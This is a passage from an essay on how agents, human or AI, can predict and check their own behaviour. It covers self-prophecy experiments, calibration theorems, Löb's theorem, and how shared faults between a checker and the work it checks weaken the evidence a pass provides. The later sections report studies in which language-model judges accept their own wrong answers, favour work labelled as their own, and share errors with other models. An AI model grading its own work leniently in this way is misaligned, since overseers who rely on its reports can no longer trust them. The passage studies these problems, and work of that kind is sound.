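| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Collect money for the American Cancer Society for three hours | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

People predicted that they would be more charitable, and more willing to refuse embarrassing requests, than the comparison groups actually were. After making these predictions, they changed their behavior towards what they had predicted, so Sherman called the errors "self-erasing".

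In the singing experiment, checking predictions only against the behaviour of the people who made them could make the predictions seem better than they were at showing what people would otherwise have done. Among people who made predictions, 44% said they would sing and 42% did, but 68% of those who made no prediction agreed to sing. The match between 44% and 42% also doesn't show that the same individuals kept to their predictions. In the charity experiment, the predicted rate was 17 percentage points above the actual rate among the people who made predictions, and 44 points above the rate in the comparison group. Researchers need a group that makes no predictions to find out what people would have done anyway. They need a similar comparison for language models, because finetuning a model to predict its behaviour can shift that behaviour.

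These experiments were small, and the uncertainty range for the essay effect extends to zero. Later attempts had mixed results. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned students the night before the 1984 presidential election. All 32 students asked for a prediction said they would vote. Excluding students whose turnout could not be confirmed, 87% of those who made a prediction voted, compared with 62% of those who made none. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a smaller difference that could easily have been due to chance.

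In Seattle in 1987, asking people to predict whether they would vote clearly raised turnout only among those who had voted in three of the last five elections. Spangenberg and Greenwald think this fits a wider pattern, in which predictions change behaviour mainly when past experience gives people no firm idea of what they will do. That would be consistent with Moran's view, since an answer can settle a question only if nothing else already has. Alan Gerber, Anton Orlich and Jennifer Smith tried to replicate the voting result with 1,160 registered voters before a 2000 presidential primary. But J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that predicting made no significant difference, whatever people's voting histories.

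Reviews of the wider literature suggest that such effects are usually small. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects for easy and socially desirable behaviour. Sherman had suggested that people who predict an action form a mental script for it and recall the script when the opportunity arises. The review found little support for that explanation or for the main alternatives.

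*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an average effect of only 0.06 standard deviations across 43 randomised trials, and signs that journals had favoured positive results. In the six preregistered trials, the estimate was −0.02, which is no detectable effect. Many of the 43 trials used long questionnaires about health rather than a single request for a prediction, so they don't directly refute Sherman, but they make it unlikely that his 27-point jump in volunteering is typical.

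For much ordinary human behaviour, then, f may be nearly flat, and we can use recorded outcomes to judge a person's forecasts without much distortion. But a public deadline or a promise to a friend could affect what a person does far more than an answer to a stranger on the telephone. Anyone scoring self-predictions should measure the effect in the case at hand, because it can't be inferred from Sherman's figures or the later averages.

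### Popper's predictor

Even an agent whose announcements have no effect on its choices faces a limit that Karl Popper described in 1950. He imagined a calculating machine that has to predict its own future states in full, which requires a complete description of its present state, including the contents of its memory. But storing the description changes the memory, so the machine has to describe the change, and storing that description changes the memory again. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write about his life than to live it.

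In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper gave a simpler argument about knowledge. Nobody can predict today exactly what they will first discover tomorrow, because predicting it in full would mean discovering it today. For example, the programmer can't say on Monday which idea will solve the bug on Tuesday, because she would then have solved it on Monday.

Both arguments are about complete predictions, and useful self-predictions are rarely complete. An agent can still say there is a 60% chance that it will think of something by Tuesday. The first argument also doesn't rule out an agent containing a description of itself, since a short computer program can print its own full source code. The difficulty is that the agent's state changes while the agent is describing it, and the agent has to finish before the event.

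A machine can avoid much of this difficulty by using a rough summary of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* points out that a machine could use up all its computing power trying to simulate another machine as powerful as itself. It might instead represent itself by a crude rule, such as "its predictions always seem to come true". This takes little computing power but can lead the machine to make self-fulfilling forecasts. If announcing one forecast would make a different outcome happen, the machine may infer that it will announce something else, and keep revising until it finds a forecast that fulfils itself. The essay suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast, much as Sherman's comparison groups showed what people do when nobody has asked them to predict their behaviour.

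Popper thought his argument supported indeterminism, even in Newtonian physics. That conclusion doesn't follow from the machine's limitation alone, because a larger machine that watched without interfering might predict everything the first one did. The argument also supports the decision view less than it may seem to, because Popper's machine never decides anything. The programmer does decide, and while she is deliberating she can't treat the outcome as already known. But once she has resolved to start with the tests, she can look up how many of her last 50 such resolutions she kept.

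## What an agent's confidence in its own accuracy shows

Before the programmer looks up how many resolutions she kept, she already has an opinion about how accurate she is. If she gives a job a 70% chance of success, the laws of probability also commit her to an estimate of how well that forecast will score. She must expect 70% to score better than any other number she could have given. She would expect the same of whatever number she believed, so this expectation isn't evidence that her self-model is accurate.

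### Why 70% looks best to someone who believes 70%

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Suppose that her credence in success is p and she considers writing down r. The Brier score she should expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and a worse score if she reports anything else. This makes the Brier score "strictly proper", meaning that every coherent forecaster, whose credences obey the laws of probability, expects any report other than her own credence to score worse.

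Now suppose that jobs of this kind really succeed half the time:

| Report | Score she expects with a credence of 0.7 | Average score if half the jobs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

She averages 0.29 and would have averaged 0.25 if she had written 0.5. She couldn't have learned this from her calculation, because it uses her mistaken 0.7 as the chance of success.

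The size of her estimate is no better as evidence. A forecaster who reports her credence expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. An employer who hired whoever expected the best (lowest) score would therefore hire the applicant with the most extreme credences. If one of Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident reviewers had given every patch a 73% chance of working when 35% of them worked, its expected score would have been 0.20 and its actual score 0.37.

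The programmer can learn from the difference between the score she expected and the score she got. Over the 100 jobs that she marked 80% or 40%, she should have expected 0.20, but she scored 0.26. She needs the recorded outcomes to discover the difference.

A coherent agent can think that someone else forecasts her work better than she does. Suppose a colleague has read the code, and she thinks he is equally likely to say 90% or 50% and will be right about the chance either way. She should still say 70%, the average of the two, but she should expect his squared error to average 0.17 (½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.25) and hers to average 0.21. She expects 70% to do better than any other number she could choose with what she knows now, but she can still ask someone who knows more.

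Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, gives an argument that reasonable credences should not imply that a different set would score better for accuracy. Someone whose credences do imply this has a reason not to rely on them. Joyce compares her to a person who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it".

He uses the argument to choose between scoring rules. Patrick Maher had defended a rule on which the penalty is the distance between the credence and the truth, partly because teachers do something similar when they average marks. Under that rule, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for keeping it and 0.30 for becoming certain. Someone who knows that a die is fair should have a credence of 5/6, for each face, that it won't come up. Under Maher's rule, she would expect a smaller penalty if she were certain of this for all six faces, although one of them must come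 up.

Joyce concludes that the rule is flawed, since 5/6 is plainly a reasonable credence. He also thinks that any coherent set of credences could be reasonable given suitable evidence, so under a good rule, an agent with any such set should expect no other set to score better. But if the rule is chosen so that every coherent agent passes this test, passing it cannot help anyone identify the accurate agents.

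### Methods that rate themselves best

Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, had asked the same question about whole methods of learning from evidence. To choose the most accurate method, you need a method for estimating accuracy, and different methods can give different answers. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where you would need to know which magazine to trust before you could rely on its ranking.

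Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. This standard is easy to meet, and he notes that even a crystal gazer's method can meet it.

If you trust a method that fails the test, you should also trust its estimate that some rival is more accurate, and so you should switch to the rival. If the rival fails too, you should switch again, and you can stop only when you reach an immodest method. Lewis therefore calls immodesty a necessary condition for "stable trust", but not a sufficient one.

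He then tried to find out how selective the condition is, using a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Each method predicts from the frequencies in a sample after adding λ imaginary cases, divided equally among the possible kinds. If there are k kinds, and s_i of the s cases in the sample belong to kind i, the probability that the next case belongs to kind i is

(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ).

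The programmer sorts her jobs into two kinds, successes and failures. If her first job succeeds and λ is 2, she gives the next job's success a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. If λ is 0, she is certain that the next job will succeed. A larger λ makes her learn more cautiously.

Lewis proved that if you measure accuracy as Carnap did, by mean squared error in estimating frequencies, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample, so requiring immodesty would settle which method to use. When there is no sample yet, or all the cases in it are alike, that method is the one with λ = 0, which would make the programmer certain of success after a single good day. Lewis thought nobody should trust that method, but he kept immodesty as a requirement and preferred to look for another measure of accuracy.

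Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, reports that Stephen Spielman proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every method in the family, from the reckless one to the cautious ones, is immodest on any evidence, so immodesty no longer helps anyone choose between them.

If failing to endorse itself counts against an agent, then endorsing itself should count at least slightly in its favour, unless we already knew that it would. Suppose that half of 100 agents are sound, and that all the sound ones and 45 of the 50 unsound ones endorse their own forecasts. Self-endorsement then raises the probability that an agent is sound from 50% to about 53% (50/95), while a failure to endorse itself shows that it is unsound. The test is therefore an easy way to catch some faults in an agent that might be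 incoherent, but passing it adds no evidence about an agent already known to be coherent.

### Certain of being calibrated

A single forecast gives a coherent agent little opportunity to discover that she is wrong. One might hope that she would at least admit, looking ahead to thousands of forecasts, that they could turn out badly calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved that she cannot. His theorem makes three assumptions:

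1. The forecaster has a single coherent probability distribution over everything she might observe, and each forecast is her probability given all she knows at the time.
2. She learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast.
3. Whoever selects the cases for checking decides whether to include each one using only information available before its outcome.

The third assumption prevents a critic from checking only the days on which it rained, but it allows many other selections, such as only the forecasts near 80% or only the jobs that followed a failure. Under the theorem, if the selection goes on forever, the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the difference between her average forecast and the observed frequency will shrink to zero.

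The proof treats forecasting as a series of fair bets. She expects the difference between each outcome and her forecast to average zero, whatever has happened before. Like a gambler's winnings at fair games, the running total of these differences can drift a long way from zero, but it grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, so the average difference tends to zero. For example, if she keeps saying 80%, she expects her success rate to have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points over 100 jobs and 0.4 points over 10,000 jobs.

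Suppose that each morning she estimates how many hours the day's job will take, choosing a number that she thinks the job has an even chance of exceeding. After 100 jobs, 80 have taken longer than she estimated. If she was coherent throughout, she gave each job an even chance of taking longer even after seeing all the earlier results, so she must regard the 80 overruns as an accident with a probability below one in a billion. She must also think that tomorrow's job has an even chance of taking longer than she estimates.

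Dawid argues that it would be incoherent for the forecaster to recalibrate by raising her probabilities, because her estimate for tomorrow already takes account of the 100 results. If she corrects it using those results, she gives two different probabilities to one event on the same information.

A coherent forecaster can still learn from her record. Carnap's method with λ = 2 is coherent, and it moves her forecasts steadily towards her success rate. But her initial distribution has to allow for learning, and the possibilities it leaves out can make her forecasts worse. Suppose she treats her jobs as independent, when in fact she succeeds 80% of the time after a success and 20% of the time after a failure. Half her jobs will succeed in the long run, her forecasts will settle near 50%, and she will look calibrated. A critic who checks only the jobs that followed a success will find that 80%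 of them succeeded, a mismatch with her forecasts that she was certain at the start would never happen.

#### Why Dawid found this destructive

Under what statisticians call Cromwell's rule, nobody should give a probability of zero to something that might happen. The rule needs exceptions, since a dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board even though it could land there, and Dawid was willing to ignore events like that. Miscalibration isn't such an exception, because most real forecasters are miscalibrated. A theory of rationality that requires people to rule it out completely seemed to him to be missing something, and this made him less confident that coherence is always a requirement.

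Dawid pointed out that the problem doesn't arise for a program that helps doctors diagnose patients, because nobody considers the program infallible and its users will modify or discard it once its predictions start to fail. He thought people should treat their own probabilities just as tentatively. He admitted that this is incoherent, that he had no clear rules for doing it, and that it might not improve their forecasts. He also wondered whether some special distribution could avoid the conflict by allowing for its own calibration record, but Oakes's result later ruled this out.

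#### Replies

The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, he noted that coherence is a mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent, though most people would expect him to be wrong within days. Kadane also stressed how much the first assumption requires. To have such a distribution, the programmer would have to say in advance how she would respond to every possible record, including discoveries that nobody has made yet, and never forget anything. If she had done all that, it is unclear why a bad run should make her abandon her plan, since the plan already covers bad runs. Also, no finite run of results contradicts a claim about the infinite long run.

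Kadane's reply seems right about ideal forecasters, but it does little to reassure real ones. The programmer hasn't planned for every possible record, so when she sees 80 overruns in 100 jobs, she should conclude that she left something out.

Every coherent forecaster is practically certain of her own long-run calibration, so Seidenfeld concluded that this certainty gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. The programmer and a colleague who disagrees with her about every job can both be sure that their own forecasts will prove well calibrated, and the theorem supports them equally.

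Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, made the complaint more precise ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In the paper's example, someone reveals an endless record of successes and failures one entry at a time, and after each entry asks the programmer whether the record will eventually settle into all successes or all failures. She is open-minded, meaning that further entries could always move her probability that it will settle above or below 50%. An adversary can show her successes until she thinks the record will probably settle, mix in failures until she thinks it probably won't, and repeat this forever. She never converges on the right answer, yet at the outset she had to assign probability zero to the records on which this happens.

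Belot also shows that these records are "typical" in the topological sense, so the agent is certain of success at a task where failure is the typical outcome. It is debatable how much this should worry her, because a set of records can be large in this sense and still have zero probability, for example when a fair coin produces the entries. But Belot's basic point doesn't depend on typicality. The agent is equally certain whether the problem is easy or nearly hopeless, so her certainty doesn't show which kind she faces.

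Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Some Bayesians reject that rule, and they can give a positive probability to never finding the truth. Gong and colleagues object in *Deceptive Credences* that the credences Elga offers as modest are not, because they support credences that can converge to certainty about a false hypothesis. Dawid had also assumed countable additivity, but he didn't think dropping it would change his general conclusion.

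*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), by Kadane, Seidenfeld and three colleagues, also answers Belot. It recalls Leonard Savage's result that investigators who start with different but not extreme views about the same few hypotheses will almost certainly come to agree as shared evidence accumulates. This result helps defend Bayesian opinions against the charge that they are merely subjective, but the defence is weaker if the true hypothesis isn't among those the investigators consider.

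### Doubting oneself coherently

The problem Dawid found in long records also appears in a single belief. A person who knows what she believes cannot coherently consider herself an anti-expert, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that milder doubts raise the same problem. If she is more than 99% sure of a claim, she cannot coherently give a 5% chance to being confidently mistaken about it, because she would then be giving the claim at least a 5% chance of being false. It seems that she cannot be coherent, know her own beliefs and seriously doubt her judgement all at once.

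The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush found a way round this by separating the programmer's credence from the objective probability that goes with it. A person's calibration curve gives, for each level of confidence x, the objective probability y that she is right when she is that confident. Write P for her credences and PR for objective probability. Roush's rule is then

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

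If the programmer is 80% sure of success, and learns that jobs she feels 80% sure about have a 60% chance of succeeding, her credence should become 60%. Before she makes this correction, she can coherently doubt her 80% as long as she is slightly unsure of either her exact credence or her calibration curve. She will always be unsure of the curve, since no one can collect enough results in a lifetime to establish it with certainty. If she thinks the true chance of success when she feels 80% sure is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, a natural compromise is 70%. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends the rule to cases where the evidence about a person's reliability, or about their own credence, is uncertain.

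According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, this approach avoids Dawid's conclusion because it represents the track record separately from the credence it is used to correct. This helps people, whose first feeling of confidence seldom takes account of everything in their log. Dawid's forecaster, however, has already used her whole log when she says 80%. The correction must also be based on outcomes. If the programmer had drawn her curve from her own expectations, it would have matched 80% confidence with 80% accuracy, and she would have corrected nothing.

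### Theories that vouch for their own proofs

A coherent forecaster always endorses its own forecasts, but a consistent formal theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, establishes this for theories whose axioms a computer could list and which include enough basic arithmetic to describe their own proofs. An inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, because every statement follows from a contradiction. So if one of these theories proved its own consistency, that would show it was inconsistent.

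Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Suppose a theory of this kind proves, for some statement A, "If A is provable, then A is true". Löb showed that the theory must then prove A itself. The argument uses a self-referring sentence:

1. Construct a sentence S that amounts to "If S is provable, then A".
2. Suppose that S is provable. The theory can then also prove that S is provable, and by combining the two it can prove A.
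3. By the assumption about A, if A is provable then A is true. So the theory has shown that if S is provable, then A.
4. But that is what S amounts to, so the theory has now proved S.
5. Since it has proved S, it can prove that S is provable, and A follows.

A theory that proved "If A is provable, then A" for every statement A would therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem follows if A is "0 = 1", because "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is another way of saying that the theory is consistent.

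Mathematicians can prove a theory consistent by using a stronger one, but then they have to ask whether the stronger theory is consistent, much like checking one gauge with another. Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't show that an agent can't validate itself. They are about what a theory can prove outright, and the programmer doesn't need to prove that her forecasts are sound. She can estimate that 60% of them come true and check the estimate against outcomes, while accepting that she could be wrong about all of it. The theorems are still a reason to be wary of blanket guarantees, because "Whatever I conclude is correct" is a dangerous principle to reason with, even for an agent whose conclusions are in fact correct.

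### Trusting one's later self

A mathematical reasoner that uses probabilities can have much of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a theory. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described "logical inductors", algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The probabilities work like market prices. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

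Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm learns to rely on its later probabilities. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability above 80%, is at least about 80%. It also learns to assign reasonable probabilities to sentences designed to make its probabilities wrong, such as "Today's probability for this sentence is below 50%". A probability clearly below 50% would make this sentence true and so be too low, while one clearly above 50% would make it false and so be too high. Over time, the algorithm's probability therefore approaches 50%. Gödel's limit still applies, so if the underlying theory is consistent, the algorithm never becomes certain that it is, although it does grow confident that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a given length.

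This self-trust is no better as evidence of accuracy than a forecaster's, since every logical inductor has it, including two that currently disagree about many statements. The calibration results are more useful because they describe the inductor's actual accuracy, not just its beliefs about its accuracy. If the inductor learns the truth of each statement soon enough, and an efficient rule selects the statements, its average error on them tends to zero. Dawid's forecaster is certain that the same will happen to her, but her certainty doesn't guarantee it.

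The guarantee has no deadline, so an inductor may be badly calibrated for as long as any user cares about. The guarantee also depends on the separate process proving only true statements. The programmer similarly depends on a test suite for her verdicts, and if she wrote the tests herself, they may contain the same mistake as the code.

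## What a check shows when checker and checked share faults

Tests that a programmer writes for her own code will probably catch some of her mistakes, so this kind of check is only partly circular. Its value depends on how many of her errors are shared faults. A fault is shared when the maker of a prediction and its checker both have it, so the checker accepts the error.

### What ten passes are worth

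Suppose a sound self-model predicts correctly 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of correct predictions and 10% of wrong ones. A sound self-model then passes a check 86.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10), and an unsound one 52.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10).

A pass is therefore about 1.65 times more likely if the self-model is sound than if it is not. This number is called a likelihood ratio, and a pass should multiply an observer's odds that the self-model is sound by it. If the checks are independent given the quality of the self-model, the ratios for successive passes multiply, and ten passes favour soundness by about 147 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should then be more than 99% sure that the self-model is sound.

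Now suppose the checker shares half of the self-model's errors and accepts those 95% of the time, as often as it accepts correct predictions. It still accepts only 10% of the other errors, so it accepts 52.5% of wrong predictions. Ten passes now favour soundness by only about 8 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in soundness from 50% to 89%. If the checker shares all of the errors, it accepts 95% of all predictions, and ten passes don't change the odds.

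| Errors the checker shares | Sound model passes | Unsound model passes | One pass, in favour | Ten passes, in favour | One failure, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 52.5% | 1.65 to 1 | 147 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Half | 90.75% | 73.75% | 1.23 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| All | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Philosophers who object to bootstrapping are mostly thinking of cases like the last row, where the check is as useless as Titelbaum's no-lose investigations. Some real checkers come close to this. On one task, the Qwen model that Suvarna and colleagues tested accepted at least 30 of its 31 failures. But a programmer who rereads her code after a night's sleep is probably somewhere in the middle, and so are most agents that check themselves with some outside help.

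The figure of 147 to 1 also depends on the ten checks being independent, and an engineer can break that independence without noticing. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a language model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when the model's answers were drawn independently, but did when all the questions in one pass over the benchmark shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ten checks run from one prompt may therefore provide less evidence than ten independent checks.

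### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

In the half-shared case, one failure counts about 2.8 to 1 against soundness, while one pass counts only 1.23 to 1 in favour, so it takes about five passes to cancel one failure. Without shared errors, two or three would be enough.

A pass is weak evidence here because sound and unsound self-models both usually pass, 91% and 74% of the time respectively. A failure is stronger evidence, since an unsound self-model fails 26% of the time and a sound one only 9%. Failures would count for more even without shared errors, because this checker accepts most work. Sharing faults widens the gap in strength between the two kinds of evidence, because the unsound self-model makes more errors and so gets more undeserved passes. The pattern would reverse with a checker that rejected most work, good or bad, since passes would then be rarer than failures.

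A failure is still far from proof that the self-model is unsound. In this example, nearly half of a sound self-model's failures are false alarms, in which the checker rejects a correct prediction. After one failure, someone who started at even odds should still think there is about a 26% chance that the self-model is sound.

The programmer is unlikely to know how many of her errors the checker shares, and this uncertainty can weaken the evidence more than she might expect. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that it shares none of them and a 10% chance that it shares them all. Ten passes then favour soundness by only about 4.4 to 1, and 20 passes by about 2.4 to 1. The longer record is weaker evidence because a working checker should have rejected two or three of 20 predictions even from a sound self-model, so 20 straight passes suggest more strongly than ten that the checker is missing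 errors.

She can reduce the uncertainty by testing the checker on mistakes of hers that customers have already found. If it accepts most of them, its approval of her new work is weak evidence that the work is correct. Mistakes she invents would be a poorer test, because she is less likely to overlook the kinds she can think of.

### Errors that contradict each other

Checking a judge's consistency can also expose random errors, as with Goldman's randomly failing eyesight, but not systematic ones. Suppose one judge answers yes-or-no questions wrong at random 20% of the time, and a second is always wrong about the same 20% of questions. If both answer every question twice, the first will give conflicting answers to 32% of them (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the second will give none. Taking the majority of five answers would cut the first judge's error rate to about 6% but leave the second's at 20%.

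McKilliam's *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* describes the same distinction in experiments where people report what they saw. Someone who sometimes presses the wrong button makes random errors, which researchers can average out over many trials. But one person may report a "brief glimpse" where another would report no experience. More trials will not remove that difference, because each person will keep using the words in their own way.

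A second checker with systematic errors of its own can still help expose the first one's, to the extent that their errors differ. McKilliam discusses an old demonstration in which you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in a bucket of lukewarm water. The water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. Since it can't be both, you know without a thermometer that at least one sensation is wrong. If both hands had been in hot water first, the bucket would have felt cool to both and you would have suspected nothing.

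### When a faulty judge finds itself faulty

Suppose the agent reviews its record and uses its judgement to conclude that this same judgement is faulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a reason to think a source unreliable undermines every belief based on that source, which here includes the agent's conclusion. If the agent therefore drops the conclusion and goes back to trusting its judgement, it has to accept the conclusion again.

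Barnett's island offers a way around the problem of shared faults. Only a fool, who answers at random, can say no when asked whether he is a knight. A listener who hears "no" should therefore conclude that the speaker is a fool. She doesn't need to trust him to conclude this, because she is relying on what she knows about who could have given that answer.

An agent can treat its verdict on itself as an event that needs explaining. Suppose that sound judges call themselves faulty 5% of the time, and that faulty judges do so 40% of the time. A faulty judge is then eight times as likely as a sound one to reach that verdict, so the verdict is evidence of a fault. If both kinds of judge call themselves faulty 60% of the time, perhaps because their teachers rewarded modesty, the verdict is no evidence either way. The agent should therefore believe the verdict only as far as it has reason to think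 that sound judges seldom reach it.

A judge's finding that it is faulty can be wrong, because a sound judge will sometimes reach that finding by mistake. The mistake doesn't confirm the finding, since one mistake doesn't make a judge unreliable.

Contradictory verdicts are better evidence that an agent's judgment is faulty than the agent merely saying so. If an agent passes a patch and later rejects the identical patch against the same requirements, one of the verdicts must be wrong, and we can know this without trusting either one. The agent still has to trust its record of the two verdicts and its ability to notice a contradiction, but doubt about how it judges code doesn't normally give it reason to doubt those.

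If an agent finds that its judgement is poor, the finding is evidence of a fault, but the agent's explanation of that fault is no more reliable than its other judgements. For example, an agent that concludes "I am a poor judge of deadlines because I am too pessimistic" has better grounds for believing that it judges deadlines poorly than for believing that pessimism is the cause. If it then withdraws the finding because its judgement can't be trusted, it should be undecided about its judgement, since it has gained no new reason to rely on it.

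### Do model judges favour their own answers?

Developers use language models to grade answers from other models, and sometimes from the same model. Several studies reported that these judges rate their own answers higher, which researchers call self-preference. Early tests were weak evidence of bias, because a strong model that rates its own answer above a weak model's may be right.

Later researchers therefore looked at questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough, because a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Only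 the difference between the two results can be due to the judge having written the answer.

They applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. They attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

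This strongly challenges the idea that judges favor answers because they wrote them, but it gives an agent little reason to trust its own checks of itself. Llama 4 Scout still gave about a third of its vote to wrong answers. If it did so because it couldn't handle those questions, then the weakness that produced the wrong answers also led it to accept them. That is a shared fault, and hiding who wrote the answers would not fix it. The method may even count some shared faults as mere uncertainty, because the substitute answer could contain the same mistake as the judge's own.

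Some self-preference remains after the correction, and it may be larger in more capable models. On open-ended questions, Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference in the three smallest Qwen2.5 models they tested, but found 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points in three progressively larger ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and paired answers of nearly equal quality. They compared how often each judge chose its own answer with a baseline that left its own answers out, and found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Asking judges to compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

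Yang and colleagues used scores from two other language models to decide which answers were equally good. The scores matched three human experts' groupings on 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. That is respectable, but any preference the two models share could affect which pairs count as equal.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of writing style by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. All ten then scored the 300 selections without being told which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind about half of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

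Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this difference reflected quality, since nearly every judge gave high marks to the models with good selections, and the weaker models got low marks from themselves as well as from others. The average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

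The judges were then told, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". All ten gave higher scores when told the work was their own. The average was about 4.9 with that label and 4.5 with the other, regardless of who had made the selection. Stories have no correct answers, so this doesn't show that judges would pass a wrong prediction because they thought it was theirs. It is still a good reason to remove the names before an agent marks its own work, and doing so has no drawback.

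### Wrong in the same way

An agent can ask a different model to check it, but this avoids shared faults only to the extent that the two models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more so when the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture. The study covered more than 350 models, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

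The 60% figure cannot be used directly in the calculation about ten passes, because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a maker and a checker each get 20 questions wrong out of 100. They both fail on ten of them, and on six of those they give the same wrong answer. They agree on 60% of their joint failures, but the checker repeats only six of the maker's 20 errors, and this 30% is the share that matters for a check. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for how often models fail together. It divides the number of cases in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong, here 6 out of 30, or 20%.

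Adding more models does not necessarily help. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 15 real models to a vote on legal questions, and the majority was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made it easier for them to outvote the models that were right. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because identifying that model required the answer key.

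*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people in a crowd, and calls the three models in effect a single oracle with noise. If the models' errors have equal variance, averaging their forecasts would reduce that variance by about 15%, compared with 67% for three forecasters whose errors were independent.

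Some of this correlation may not come from shared faults. Three forecasters who knew that a coin was fair would all say 50%, and whichever way it landed, all three would miss by the same amount in the same direction. When researchers measure errors against outcomes, even perfect forecasters can have highly correlated errors on uncertain questions. To identify shared faults, researchers would have to know how predictable the events were, or compare the models with people who forecast the same questions.

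### Getting a second opinion

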